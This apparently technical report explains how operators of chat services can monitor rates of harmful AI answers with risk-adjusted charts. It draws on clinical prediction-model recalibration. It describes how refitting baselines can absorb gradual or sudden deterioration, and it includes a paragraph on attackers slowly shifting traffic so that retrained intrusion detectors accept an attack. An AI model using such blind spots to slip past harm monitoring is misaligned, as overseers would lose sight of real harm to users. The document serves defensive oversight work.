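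A chatbot's memory of past conversations creates cases that older baselines lack. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's ability to refer to previous conversations makes it harder to apply safety measures consistently. In May 2026, OpenAI described safety summaries that carry relevant context forward to help ChatGPT recognize harmful intent across conversations. Two users can now send identical requests that carry different risks because of what they wrote in earlier conversations. A risk model that uses only the current request assigns both the same probability, and a baseline from before the feature existed has no data for estimating how much weight the earlier conversations should get.

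Labels change along with the product. OpenAI keeps revising the detailed guides that define undesired answers, and cautions that later measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones. Even under a fixed guide, the clinicians who rated answers agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time, so replacing some of them could change the recorded rate. OpenAI also explains that automated detection has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of rare unsafe conversations. A small change in that trade-off can look like a large change in harm.

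OpenAI estimates that about 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts and about 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. It expects these estimates may change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour change. Only a change in users' behaviour is a real change in case mix. If the 0.05% rose to 0.08% next year, an operator would need to apply the old definitions to the new messages to know whether more people were in distress.

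The October figures are relative reductions. OpenAI's post gives neither the number of bad answers in real traffic nor the number expected under a fixed risk model for the conversations received, so readers cannot calculate an observed-to-expected ratio. Part of the reduction could also come from a change in the conversations themselves. The EuroSCORE record measures how fast a baseline goes out of date in surgery, but the October figures do not measure this for AI harm monitoring. The claim that an AI baseline goes out of date within weeks is an inference from the size of the reported improvements.

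### A release that is safer for most requests and worse in long conversations

According to THE Journal, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards worked well in short conversations but could become less reliable in long ones. After the October update, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations, but another release could be less reliable.

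Suppose an operator charts individual requests with a very simple risk model:

log[p/(1 − p)] = −9.21 + 1.79 × L

L is 1 if the request comes late in a long conversation and 0 otherwise. The number of earlier messages is known before the answer exists, so the model can use it. The formula gives a risk of 1 in 10,000 for ordinary requests and 6 in 10,000 for late ones, and both are right for the old release. The new release halves the first risk and doubles the second. In the next million requests, the operator finds:

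| Requests | Number | Expected harms | Actual harms | Observed/expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900,000 | 90 | 45 | 0.50 |
| Late in a long conversation | 100,000 | 60 | 120 | 2.00 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 150 | 165 | 1.10 |

The total of 165 is well within chance variation for an expected 150, but within each group the difference between the observed and expected counts is far too large to be chance. A chart for the whole service, with R = 2 and a limit of 4.5, would take about 1.1 million requests on average to signal. A chart for the late requests alone would signal after about 16,000 late requests, which occur among about 160,000 requests in all.

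Both numbers in the formula are now wrong. The correct model for the new release is

log[p/(1 − p)] = −9.90 + 3.18 × L

The constant has fallen by 0.69 and the weight for long conversations has risen by 1.39. If the operator corrected only the overall level, every expected risk would rise by 10%. The total would then be right, but the model already predicts twice as much harm from ordinary requests as occurs, and the correction would increase that overestimate.

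Other parts of the model may still be accurate. If medical questions were nine times as risky as everyday ones before the release, and the release changed both risks by the same factor, a weight for medical topics would still be correct. But weights that are still correct can hide the failure. The one-feature model's calibration slope of 1.77 is an obvious warning, whereas in a model with dozens of other features that still work, the slope would be much closer to 1.

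If the old model had no term for conversation length, the change would be even harder for the operator to detect. If long conversations were equally common in every topic, each topic would show about 10% more harm than expected. This would look like a small overall increase, even though one group of requests had become twice as dangerous.

Including the length also has a drawback, because the AI system can influence it. Suppose the new release is also more engaging, and late requests double to 200,000 in every million. The expected number of harms is now 200, and 280 occur. That is 130 more than before the release, but the chart shows only 80 of them as unexpected, because the model adjusts for the other 50 as the result of a riskier case mix. If people stay longer because of the way the new release talks to them, the release is responsible for those 50 as well.

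## When and how to recalibrate

An operator can sometimes recalibrate an outdated risk model instead of replacing it. Recalibration can range from correcting one number to refitting every weight, and larger updates need many more labelled harms.

### Four levels of update

Call the old model's log odds of harm Z₀. It is the sum of a constant and a weight for each feature x₁, x₂ and so on. An update replaces Z₀ with a new value Z, and the four usual forms are, in order of the data they need:

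- Intercept only: Z = a + Z₀
- Intercept and slope: Z = a + bZ₀
- Full refit: Z = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …
- New features: Z = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + …

An intercept-only update estimates one number, with a standard error of about 0.1 if the data contain 100 harms. Adding a slope multiplies all the old weights by the same factor b. A full refit estimates every weight again, and an extended refit also adds features u₁, u₂ and so on that the old model lacked.

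Suppose a model sorts requests into three separate groups: 900,000 ordinary requests with a risk of 1 in 10,000, 100,000 medical ones with a risk of 9 in 10,000, and 100,000 late in long conversations with a risk of 6 in 10,000. A new release halves the first two risks and doubles the third. After each update, the model expects these harms:

| | Ordinary | Medical | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harms | 45 | 45 | 120 |
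| Old model | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| Intercept only | 79 | 79 | 53 |
| Intercept and slope | 56 | 96 | 58 |
| Full refit | 45 | 45 | 120 |

All three updates give the correct total of 210. But the intercept-only update makes the late requests look even safer than before, and updating the slope makes the medical estimate worse. The slope rises to 1.24 because one risky group has become more dangerous, but this raises the estimates for both risky groups compared with the intercept-only update. Only the refit lowers the medical estimate and raises the late one, as the new release requires.

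A model refitted on few harms can fit chance patterns instead of real ones. To limit this, Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, updated a model for early pregnancies in two steps. They corrected its intercepts and slopes, then let each weight move away from its corrected value, with a penalty that grew with the size of the move. This improved calibration. For a chat service, the penalty would keep the weight for a rare language near its corrected value until enough harms accumulated to justify a change.

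New features are a further problem because the old records may not contain them. Nieboer, Vergouwe and Ankerst (2016), in *Improving prediction models with new markers*, found that re-estimating every weight on a small sample that included the new feature led to overfitting. Pooling the old and new data and estimating the missing values worked well in all their scenarios. A feature such as "used the new search tool" is easier, because its value for every old request is "no".

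### Choosing a level with a closed test

An operator could test each level against the old model and adopt any that fits significantly better, but several tests give several chances of a false positive. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method for updating*, put the tests in a fixed order that keeps the overall error rate close to the chosen level. Each test uses twice the difference in log-likelihood between the full refit and a simpler model. With q weights besides the intercept, the steps are:

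1. Compare the refit with the old model, using a chi-squared test with q + 1 degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, keep the old model.
2. Otherwise, compare the refit with the intercept-only update, using q degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, adopt the intercept-only update.
3. Otherwise, compare the refit with the intercept-and-slope update, using q − 1 degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, adopt that update. If it is, adopt the refit.

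In the three-group example, the first statistic is about 102, far above the 5% threshold of 7.8, and the later tests are just as clear, so the procedure selects the refit. With a twentieth of the traffic and the same proportions, the first statistic would be about 5, and the operator would keep a model that is wrong for every group.

Vergouwe and colleagues applied the procedure to three medical models. One predicted whether prostate cancer was harmless. Harmless cancers were more common in the new sample of 278 men than among the original patients (49% against 20%), and the procedure selected the intercept-only update. A full refit would have had a calibration slope of 0.86 after correction for overfitting, while the old weights had a slope of 1.01. For 822 patients with brain injuries, of whom 281 died, the procedure selected the full refit, but on smaller samples of the same patients it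 usually selected a simpler option.

Another simulation used data for which the existing model was correct. With five events per weight, the procedure wrongly updated the model in 7 to 8% of samples, slightly above the intended 5%. In the prostate example, its average squared error in the weights was 1.0, compared with 8.0 for refitting every time. This comparison favours cautious updating because the existing model needed no update.

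The closed procedure's first test can miss a simple change in level when the model has many weights. Suppose a model with 30 weights expects 100 harms and 130 occur, with no other change. A direct test of the level gives a statistic of 8.2 on one degree of freedom, which is strong evidence of a change. That first test has 31 degrees of freedom, and chance differences in the weights typically raise its statistic to about 38, below the threshold of 45. An operator with a large model should therefore also test the level directly.

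### What comparisons of strategies found

*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) used six years of US lung transplant data. The team fitted a 15-parameter model to data from 2007–2009, which included 508 deaths, then updated it every quarter and tested each version on the next quarter's patients. An average quarter had 60 deaths. The table gives the calibration slope and the Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic, which sums the squared gaps between observed and expected deaths across risk groups (lower is better).

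| Strategy, applied every quarter | Statistic, 1 quarter of data | Slope, 1 quarter | Statistic, 8 quarters of data | Slope, 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 291 | 0.79 | 291 | 0.79 |
| Intercept only | 29 | 0.76 | 32 | 0.80 |
| Intercept and slope | 19 | 0.77 | 22 | 0.92 |
| Closed test | 118 | 0.12 | 42 | 0.64 |
| Full refit | 358 | 0.02 | 25 | 0.76 |

Refitting the model on one quarter's data, with four deaths per parameter, was worse than never updating it. The refitted model's predictions had almost no relation to who died (slope 0.02). In seven of the 24 quarters, one of the risk factors did not occur in any patient, so the refit could not estimate its weight. With eight quarters of data, or about 480 deaths, the refit performed almost as well as the simpler updates. Correcting only the intercept removed most of the error, whether it used one quarter or eight.

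These results somewhat overstate how well quarterly updating would work. The outcome was death within a year, so a real hospital system would have to wait a year before using each quarter's data. Labels for chat answers can arrive within days, but a service may record far fewer than 60 harms a quarter.

The best level of updating also depends on the kind of change. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, built a test for choosing an update that also works for machine-learning models without a simple list of weights. In simulations, it generally recommended an intercept correction when the outcome rate changed, a refit when the links between features and outcome changed, and little or no updating when the case mix changed. On real hospital data, it chose simpler updates from small samples than later results justified.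 In a follow-up, *Comparison of Prediction Model Performance Updating Protocols* (2020), occasional updates chosen by this test, mostly recalibrations, gave better calibration than refitting every year or never updating.

*Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* summarizes a later study by the same group, which applied the approach to a model of kidney injury after heart catheterization in US veterans' hospitals. Over six years, the original model had an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.75. Annual retraining brought the ratio to 0.94, and updating when a monitor found a problem brought it to 1.01, with one retraining and two recalibrations. The original model made most of the 18 regions look better than expected. Both updated versions showed two regions where results were getting worse.

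### How much past data to use

A longer window of past data contains more harms but also more outdated ones. Suppose an operator records e harms a month, and the normal harm rate drifts by a fraction d each month. A baseline fitted on the last T months contains eT harms, so its squared relative sampling error is 1/(eT). The data are T/2 months old on average, which adds an error of about dT/2. Together,

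squared relative error ≈ 1/(eT) + d²T²/4

This is smallest when T³ = 2/(ed²). The formula is a new approximation, not a published result. It assumes the drift is steady and harmless, so that the operator is right to follow it.

| Harms a month | Drift a month | Best window | Harms in window | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 3 months | 585 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 14 months | 280 | 7% |
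| 20 | 2% | 6 months | 126 | 11% |
| 20 | 10% | 2 months | 43 | 19% |
| 2 | 2% | 14 months | 27 | 24% |

EuroSCORE's drift is roughly 0.6% a month. With a drift of 2% a month and 20 harms a month, even the best window leaves an error of 11%, enough to halve a chart's in-control ARL or more than double it. With two harms a month, the best window leaves an error of 24%. To reduce the error further, the operator has to label more answers or count a milder and more common kind of harm.

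The exact length of the window matters little. In the 11% case, a three-month or twelve-month window would give an error of 13 to 14%. The error depends more on how long the baseline stays in use, because the baseline keeps ageing. A baseline fitted on six months of data has an error of about 12% after one month of use, 15% after three, 20% after six and 31% after a year. An operator can therefore use a long window and still update often, as Schnellinger and colleagues did with eight quarters of data and quarterly updates.

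### When to update

Risk models can be recalibrated on a fixed schedule. QRISK is updated every year, according to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*. Danish hospitals have also used a yearly schedule, with a new model planned for each January. Rasmussen, Ulrichsen and Nørgaard (2018), in *Use of risk-adjusted CUSUM charts to monitor 30-day mortality in Danish hospitals*, describe a model fitted to about 438,000 admissions from 2014 and used for the charts of 24 hospital units in 2015. A fixed date prevents anyone from choosing a moment that makes the results look good. Without one, updates may also be rare. Schnellinger and colleagues note that the US score for allocating donor lungs, adopted in 2005, had only two updates, in 2010 and 2015. The drawback of a fixed schedule is that a refit may come due when there is little data. At two harms a month, a quarterly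 refit would use only six harms.

Recalibrating after every 100 harms keeps the sampling error of the level near 10%, however much traffic the service gets. But if the service really gets worse, harms accumulate faster and the next update comes sooner. Updating after a fixed number of expected harms avoids this, because the old model's predictions don't rise when the service gets worse.

**At each release.** The American College of Cardiology set up a group to revise its kidney injury model for a new version of its registry's dataset, according to its *CathPCI Registry AKI risk model methodology document*. AI services have a stronger reason to revise their risk models at each release, since a release can change the risks overnight. But few harms have been recorded just after a release. With twenty harms, the estimate of the new level has a standard error of 22%, so replacing the old baseline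 helps only if the release changed the level by more than about that much. The improvements of 65 to 80% that OpenAI estimated for sensitive conversations in October 2025 would clearly be large enough, but the change from a routine release might not be. Until more harms are recorded, a penalized update is a reasonable compromise between keeping the old baseline and replacing it.

**When a monitor signals.** In reactive updating, the operator checks calibration regularly and updates the model only if calibration crosses a set threshold. In proactive updating, the operator tries several updates whenever new data arrive and adopts the best. *Implementation of a dynamic model updating pipeline provides a systematic process* (Tanner, Diaz-Ordaz and Keogh, 2024) compares the two on ten years of cystic fibrosis data, and both did better overall than a model without updates. Tanner and colleagues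 warn that reactive updating can respond slowly to a new treatment, because few treated patients have had an outcome yet. They therefore suggest forcing an update when outside information indicates a need for one. For an AI operator, a major release could be such a reason to update.

A monitor can also help choose the window of cases for refitting. *Detection of calibration drift in clinical prediction models to inform model updating* (2020) combines a continuously updated calibration curve with a window that adapts to the data. *One or two things we know about concept drift* explains AdWin, a popular adaptive-window method, which splits the recent record at every possible point, compares the average error before and after each split, and dates the change to the split with the largest difference. The operator can then refit the model on the cases after that date.

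The calibration monitor and the harm chart both respond to an excess of harms over expectation. If a signal from the monitor triggered a refit automatically, a real deterioration would trigger one too, so someone has to look for the cause first. A sensible routine for most services would be to check calibration monthly and after each release, correct the level when the evidence is clear and the cause is harmless, and refit all the weights only after several hundred harms.

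### What to do with the running sum

After any update, the operator needs a new control limit, because the old one was set for the old model and its case mix. Rasmussen and colleagues used simulation to set a separate limit for each hospital unit, aiming for one false alarm every 25 years. The operator must also decide what to do with the running sum, which measures evidence against the old baseline.

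Resetting the chart's running sum to zero is simple but discards the evidence accumulated so far. If the sum is 3 and the limit is 4.5, three more harms in quick succession would cause a signal, but after a reset it would take seven.

Frequent resets can make a chart nearly useless because they discard evidence before enough has accumulated to signal. For a service with two expected harms a month, a chart with R = 2, a limit of 4.5 and no resets takes about five months on average to signal a doubling of harm. If the operator resets it every month, the sum has only about a 2% chance of reaching the limit before the next reset, so the average delay exceeds four years. Resets also make false alarms rarer, so the operator could lower the limit. But even signalling at seven harms in a month, which keeps false alarms about as rare as on the original chart, would take nine months on average to detect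 the doubling.

Carrying the old sum over keeps the evidence but also any error from the old baseline. If the old model predicted too little harm, part of the sum comes from that error. Rasmussen and colleagues instead recalculated the sum under the new model. To start the 2015 charts, they set each chart to zero at the beginning of 2014, ran it through that year's patients with the new expected risks, and carried the final value into January 2015.

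With this method, the starting value could reflect a rise in the death rate late in 2014, but not a rate that was high all year. The model was fitted to the same 2014 data and included a term for each hospital, so each hospital's expected deaths for the year equalled its actual deaths.

Rasmussen and colleagues call their method heuristic and mention starting the sum halfway to the limit as a more conventional choice. That speeds up detection if something is already wrong but causes more early false alarms. They also did not reset the sum after an alarm, because about three months passed before anyone could analyse the alarm. Cook, Coory and Webster (2011), in *Exponentially weighted moving average charts to compare observed and expected values*, argue similarly for a chart that never resets, because hospitals very rarely stop or abruptly change a process of care. An AI operator can withdraw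 a model within hours, and a reset makes more sense after that kind of change than after a refit of the risk model.

### Updating after every case

Instead of updating at intervals, an operator can re-estimate the level continuously. Steiner and Mackay (2014), in *Monitoring risk-adjusted medical outcomes allowing for changes over time*, do this by giving recent patients more weight. After t patients, the weight wᵢ of patient i is proportional to (1 − λ)^(t − i), where λ is a small constant. With λ = 0.01, a patient's weight halves about every 69 operations. The chart finds the intercept that solves

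Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

where yᵢ is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the risk under that intercept. Weighted deaths then equal weighted expected deaths, so this amounts to an intercept-only update after every operation. The chart plots the resulting risk for a standard patient, with a 95% confidence band, against a fixed standard of 4.1%. Because the standard doesn't move, a worsening surgeon cannot pull it up.

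For one surgeon in the UK cardiac data, the whole band first rose above the standard at the 218th patient, in September 1995. When Steiner and Mackay also re-estimated the weight of the Parsonnet score from this surgeon's patients, the band widened and the whole of it first rose above the standard 17 patients later.

Choosing λ involves the same trade-off between bias and precision as choosing a window length. A larger λ makes the estimate follow changes more quickly but also makes it noisier. For steady drift, exponential weights give about the same bias and precision as a plain window of N cases when λ = 2/N. A λ of 0.01 therefore corresponds to 200 cases, and a chat service with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would usually have no harmful answers in that many. To match the six-month window with 126 harms, λ would have to be about 0.0000016.

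Steiner and Mackay's 95% band applies to a single moment, so an operator who checks it after every case has many chances of a false alarm. Nobody has calculated the false alarm rate for this use, and Steiner and Mackay do not present their method as a control chart.

In *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance*, Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does (2019) simulated industrial charts with control limits, re-estimating the normal mean and spread after every sample of five measurements but leaving out samples that caused a signal. The intended in-control ARL was 370. CUSUM charts fitted on 200 samples and never updated had an average ARL of 257, and a tenth of them were below 106. After updates with 1,800 further in-control samples, the average was 346 and a tenth were below 298. This matched charts fitted on 2,000 samples from the start, so the small first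 baseline had no lasting effect on performance.

The results were worse when the process sometimes went wrong during the updates. In one scenario, each sample had a 1% chance of starting a shift of half a standard deviation, which lasted until the chart signalled. The CUSUM's average ARL was 344 if the operator could find when each shift had begun and remove the affected samples, and 226 otherwise. With larger and more frequent shifts, it was 219 without tracing, compared with 371 for a Shewhart chart, which caught almost every bad sample immediately and so kept it out of the baseline. Huberts and colleagues recommend continuous updating when the operator can explain signals and trace shifts back to their start. Otherwise, they advise choosing the chart by the size of shift expected.

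Continuous updating is a bigger problem for a harm chart than for these CUSUMs. A harm chart may need about 97,000 requests to signal a doubling of harm, and by then a continuous update has already counted nearly all of them as normal. The industrial charts signal shifts in both directions, so a distorted mean gave them more false alarms, whereas a chart that signals only increases would become less sensitive.

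## How refitting can absorb a real deterioration

Refitting a risk model assumes that the data used reflect normal performance. If the AI system was getting worse while those data were collected, the refitted model predicts the extra harm, so the chart no longer counts it as unexpected. This problem, called baseline absorption, is nearly as old as risk-adjusted charts.

Poloniecki, Valencia and Littlejohns (1998), in *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate*, monitored 3,983 heart operations at St George's Hospital in London against a standard recalculated after each operation. They compared the latest run of patients, just long enough to contain 16 expected deaths, with all earlier operations. In the first 1,338 operations, deaths were 39% below the Parsonnet prediction. The score predicted 26.4 deaths among the next 313 patients, which meant 16 at the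 earlier level of performance. There were 27 deaths, and the chart crossed its limit at operation 1,651.

Those 27 deaths were then counted in the earlier results against which the chart judged later patients. Over the whole series, deaths were only 26% below the Parsonnet prediction. A standard based on that figure allows about 21% more deaths among the same patients than the standard after 1,338 operations did. The surgeons may not have got worse, since the early results may have been lucky and the differences between calendar years were not statistically significant. But the standard would have loosened in the same way if the surgeons had got worse.

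Steiner and colleagues objected that this kind of updating helps when the first estimate is poor but may let small, gradual changes go undetected. It also makes the chart's run lengths very hard to calculate. Woodall (2006), in *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance*, complains more generally that medical charts often don't clearly separate Phase I from Phase II. At St George's, every operation was first monitored and later added to the baseline. According to Woodall, Poloniecki and colleagues later defended their chart by saying that a CUSUM needs an external standard, but a hospital can instead fit the CUSUM's baseline to its own past data and then keep it fixed.

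### Why the data cannot identify the cause

More data would not solve the problem. Even with unlimited labelled requests, a refitting rule could not tell a harmless change from a deterioration, for these reasons:

1. The rule receives only each request's recorded features and whether the answer was harmful. From these it can learn the mix of recorded features and the current harm rate for each kind of request, but nothing else.
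2. Requests of the same recorded kind differ in ways that nobody records. The harm rate for that kind is an average over those differences.
3. The average can rise because more requests are risky in an unrecorded way, or because the AI model handles the same requests worse. Both can produce exactly the same data.
4. The operator wants a refit if the users have changed and an alarm if the model has got worse.

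Whatever the rule does with those data, it does in both situations, so it must be wrong in one of them. In symbols, with x for the recorded features and u for an unrecorded one, the rule can estimate only the left-hand side of

P(harm | x) = Σᵤ P(harm | x, u) × P(u | x)

Suppose some people who ask medical questions have a serious illness they don't mention, and the answers they get are more often harmful. The risks below are per 10,000 medical requests.

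| | Share of requests from ill users | Risk for other users | Risk for ill users | Recorded harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 5 | 45 | 9 |
| More ill users | 32.5% | 5 | 45 | 18 |
| Worse AI model | 10% | 10 | 90 | 18 |

The recorded rate doubles either way. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) proves the general point behind the second row: when an unrecorded variable shifts, the outcome rate for given recorded features generally changes, even though the rate given both those features and the unrecorded variable stays fixed. If the unrecorded variable also influences the recorded features, the feature mix, the outcome rate and the relation between them can all change at once, as Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues explain in *When Shift Happens* (2025). The relation that stays stable involves the unrecorded variable,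 so it is absent from the recorded data.

A signal from a frozen baseline, a risk model kept unchanged as a fixed standard, is just as ambiguous, but it prompts somebody to look for the cause. An automatic refit adjusts the model as if the harmless explanation were true, without anybody having considered whether it is.

### Assumptions that would settle it

The argument fails if the operator can add an assumption or outside information. The simplest assumption is that the recorded features cover everything relevant. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) shows that a changed conditional rate can be read as a changed process if there are no unobserved confounders and the right variables are adjusted for. A chart user who reads every signal as a deterioration is assuming this. Steiner and colleagues advise against reading signals this way even in surgery, where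 the risk factors are much better understood, and want an independent clinician to examine the deaths behind each signal.

Periodic refitting also assumes that a slow rise in harm comes from changes in the users, but a product can get worse slowly too. An operator may make dozens of small changes to its instructions and tools, each of which makes it slightly worse. A sudden rise can also come from the users, because a new group can arrive overnight. The speed of a rise would indicate its cause if users changed only gradually and AI models changed only at releases.

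The operator could instead restrict what a refit may change, for instance by letting it update the weight for medical questions but not the risk of everyday ones. The refit then cannot absorb a deterioration in everyday answers, but it would still absorb one confined to medical answers, such as the one in the table.

*Beyond Reweighting* (2024) argues that observed shifts in features can help predict the unobserved shift in outcomes given those features. By that reasoning, if the recorded traffic has hardly changed, a large hidden change among the users is less likely, and the AI model becomes the more likely cause. This is a reasonable working rule, but it would point to the model in both of the changed situations in the table, because the recorded mix is the same in each.

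Drawing stronger conclusions requires a proxy, a recorded variable that depends on the hidden one. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (2022) proves that when a hidden variable shifts, the new relation between features and outcomes can be recovered, given suitable proxies and limits on the hidden variable. For example, the hidden variable must not have more categories than the observed variables that carry information about it. An operator could use this method to predict how much harm the change in users should cause, and treat any further increase as a possible deterioration. This assumes that nothing else has changed the relation between the proxy and the hidden variable.

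The most direct solution is to record the missing variable. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020) gives the example of a model trained on the general population to predict heart disease from features such as obesity, then used on recent smokers. Its predictions fail because smoking is not recorded. If smoking is the only unmeasured variable that changed, recording it makes the relation between the features and heart disease stable again.

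In the medical example, reviewers could read 200 conversations from before the rise and 200 from after it, looking for signs of serious illness. They should find about 20 in the earlier sample. In the later sample they should find about 65 if the users changed and about 20 if the model got worse, a difference too large to be chance. This check takes little work because reviewers can use typical requests and don't have to find harmful answers. It works only if the illness shows in the conversation and somebody thinks to look for it.

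### Harm that grows slowly

The size of the problem depends on the refit schedule. Suppose a chart has R = 2 and a limit of 4.5, and each month the operator sets the expected level of harm to the average of the previous six months. The running sum carries over. Traffic stays constant, but the AI system gets worse by a fraction g each month. After the first six months, the ratio of actual to expected harm settles at

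k = 6/[(1 + g)⁻¹ + (1 + g)⁻² + … + (1 + g)⁻⁶]

The table compares this with a frozen baseline. Its figures, and those below for a sudden doubling, were calculated for this report rather than taken from published results, and they leave out random error in the refits.

| Growth in harm per month | Time for harm to double | Observed/expected with monthly refits | Observed/expected after a year, frozen baseline |
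|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 months | 1.04 | 1.13 |
| 3% | 23 months | 1.11 | 1.43 |
| 6% | 12 months | 1.22 | 2.01 |
| 12% | 6 months | 1.46 | 3.90 |

If harm grows by 3% a month, it doubles in about two years, but the operator never sees it more than about 11% above expectation. The sum drifts upwards only when the ratio of observed to expected harm passes 1.44, which requires growth of nearly 12% a month. At 11% a month, harm reaches three and a half times its old level within a year while the sum drifts down on average.

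The refitted chart may signal by chance, about once every 160 expected harms at a ratio of 1.11, compared with once every 350 when nothing is wrong. For a service that starts with two harms a month, the chance of a signal during the two years in which harm doubles is roughly 30%, compared with 13% if there is no deterioration. An investigator could easily dismiss such a signal because the recent figures would look almost normal.

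With a frozen baseline, the ratio passes 1.44 after just over a year and reaches 2 after two years. Lengthening the refit window raises the ratio slowly. At 3% growth, it settles at 1.21 with a 12-month window and 1.42 with a 24-month one. Comparing with all earlier data, as the St George's chart did, absorbs less of the deterioration. If two stable years come before two years of 3% growth, the ratio reaches 1.66 by the end. However, the stable years lose influence as the record grows, and the method also keeps data that are out of date for harmless reasons.

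In computer security, attackers can cause the same failure deliberately. Some intrusion detectors learn what normal network traffic looks like and retrain regularly on recent traffic. Sending very unusual traffic at once would set off an alarm, but an attacker can start with slightly unusual traffic and make it a little stranger after each retraining. If the changes are gradual enough to avoid the alarm, the detector learns to accept the attack. A chat service can deteriorate that slowly without anyone intending it.

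### Harm that doubles overnight

A sudden change is easier to detect, but the operator has limited time to detect it. Suppose a release doubles harm on the first day of a month and the operator refits monthly as before. The table gives harms and changes in the running sum as multiples of e, the old monthly number of harms.

| Month after release | Expected harms | Actual harms | Average change in sum | Sum at end of month |
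|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | +0.39 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 2 | +0.22 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 2 | +0.05 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 2 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2 | −0.28 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 1.83 | 2 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 7 | 2.00 | 2 | −0.61 | 0 |

Each refit replaces one normal month in the window with a bad one. On average, the sum rises by a total of 0.66e over three months, where e is the expected number of harms a month, and then falls. On this average path, it reaches the limit of 4.5 only if e is at least about 7 (4.5/0.66).

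A random cluster of harms can push the sum over the limit early, so the charts of many services with fewer than 7 harms a month will still signal. By a rough calculation, the chance of a signal in the first six months is about one in two for a service with three expected harms a month, and about one in five for a service with one. If the chart doesn't signal in that time, it probably won't for years, because the doubled rate is now its baseline.

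If the baseline is frozen, no refit can absorb the deterioration, and the sum keeps climbing until the chart signals, on average after about 10 expected harms. That takes about three months at three expected harms a month and ten months at one.

Absorption also makes the chart least sensitive just after the operator fixes the fault, when they most need to know whether the repair worked. If the repair happens in month 8, the baseline will still be twice the normal rate. If the fault then returned a month later, harm would be only 9% above expectation.

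### Waiting for evidence that all is well

An operator could delay each refit until the recent data look normal. Huberts, Goedhart and Does (2022) tested such a rule, proposed by Capizzi and Masarotto, on industrial charts of continuous measurements in *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning*. Under this rule, the operator squares each new measurement's distance from the baseline mean, in standard deviations, and may update once the sum of the squares falls below 1.5n − 50, where n is the number of new measurements.

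A large shift makes the total of the squares grow too fast for an update, but a small shift does not. With a baseline of 50 measurements, the average square is 1.06 when nothing is wrong and 1.32 after a shift of half a standard deviation. Both are below 1.5, so the allowance eventually overtakes the total in both cases. In simulations of a Shewhart chart with an intended in-control ARL of 370, more than 60% of charts had absorbed data from a shift of that size before signalling.

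Updating the baseline sometimes improved the charts even when it absorbed bad data. A baseline of 50 measurements is imprecise, so its limits need a wide safety margin. Adding 115 measurements shrank the margin from 3.61 to 3.26 standard deviations. Even when all 115 came from a process that had shifted by a quarter of a standard deviation, the updated limits were more accurate on average. In a case study of bolt tightening at a truck manufacturer, a chart that was updated faster also detected a change about two batches earlier. With 500 or more baseline measurements, updating often made the charts worse, and Huberts and colleagues recommend leaving the baseline alone if the process may shift by a standard deviation or less.

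The same trade-off applies to harm counts. A baseline with 20 harms has a standard error of 22%. Suppose the operator adds data with 80 more harms, collected after the true rate had risen by 10%. The new baseline is about 8% too high on average, but its standard error falls to 10%, so its typical total error is about 13%. The refit makes the baseline more accurate overall but biases it in the direction that hides harm. An operator with several hundred baseline harms gains much less precision from the same refit.

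Excluding the cases that caused a signal does not fully protect the baseline, because bad data also accumulate before the signal. In the 2019 simulations by Huberts and colleagues, a chart that gives recent measurements more weight flagged about 75% of the samples taken during frequent shifts of three standard deviations, and the rest went into the baseline. After 1,800 updates, the chart's in-control average run length was 44, compared with 343 when the operator could trace and remove the bad samples.

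### A first baseline that already contains a bad period

A model can also absorb a deterioration before monitoring begins. Woodall and colleagues observe that the baseline period for surgical charts is usually "somewhat arbitrarily selected" and call for more research on how to analyse baseline data. If a twelve-month baseline includes three months in which a faulty filter doubled the rate of harm, the baseline average is 25% above normal. Once the filter works again, k is 0.8, and a later doubling takes about twice as long to detect as it should. If the fault lasted six months of the baseline, k is 0.67 and the sum does not climb on average even after harm doubles.

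Paynabar, Jin and Yeh (2012) developed a risk-adjusted chart for checking baseline data. Its change-point test looks for a point in the record where separate risk models for the periods before and after fit much better than one model for the whole. If the test finds one, the chart's operator can investigate and leave out the bad period.

The test needs enough harms to detect the change. If the normal rate is five harms a month and the three bad months come last, the test compares about 45 harms in nine months with 30 in three. Twice the log-likelihood difference is then about 8.1, well above the 5% threshold of 3.84 for a split at a known date. If the normal rate is two harms a month, the figure is only 3.2, which would not be significant even if the operator knew when the filter failed. The threshold is higher for an unknown date because the test tries many splits.

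A change-point test also cannot detect a problem that lasted for the whole baseline period. *Flexible risk-adjusted surveillance procedures for autocorrelated binary series* (Gombay, Hussein and Steiner, 2015) tested one surgeon in the UK cardiac data against two baselines. The test against a standard drawn from many surgeons signalled at the 693rd patient that the Parsonnet score had a different effect on this surgeon's death rate, but a test against the surgeon's own first 450 patients found no change. The surgeon may have differed from colleagues all along, in which case the personal baseline had absorbed the difference. The two results are not directly comparable, because the tests used different statistics and only the one based on the surgeon's own history allowed for estimation error.

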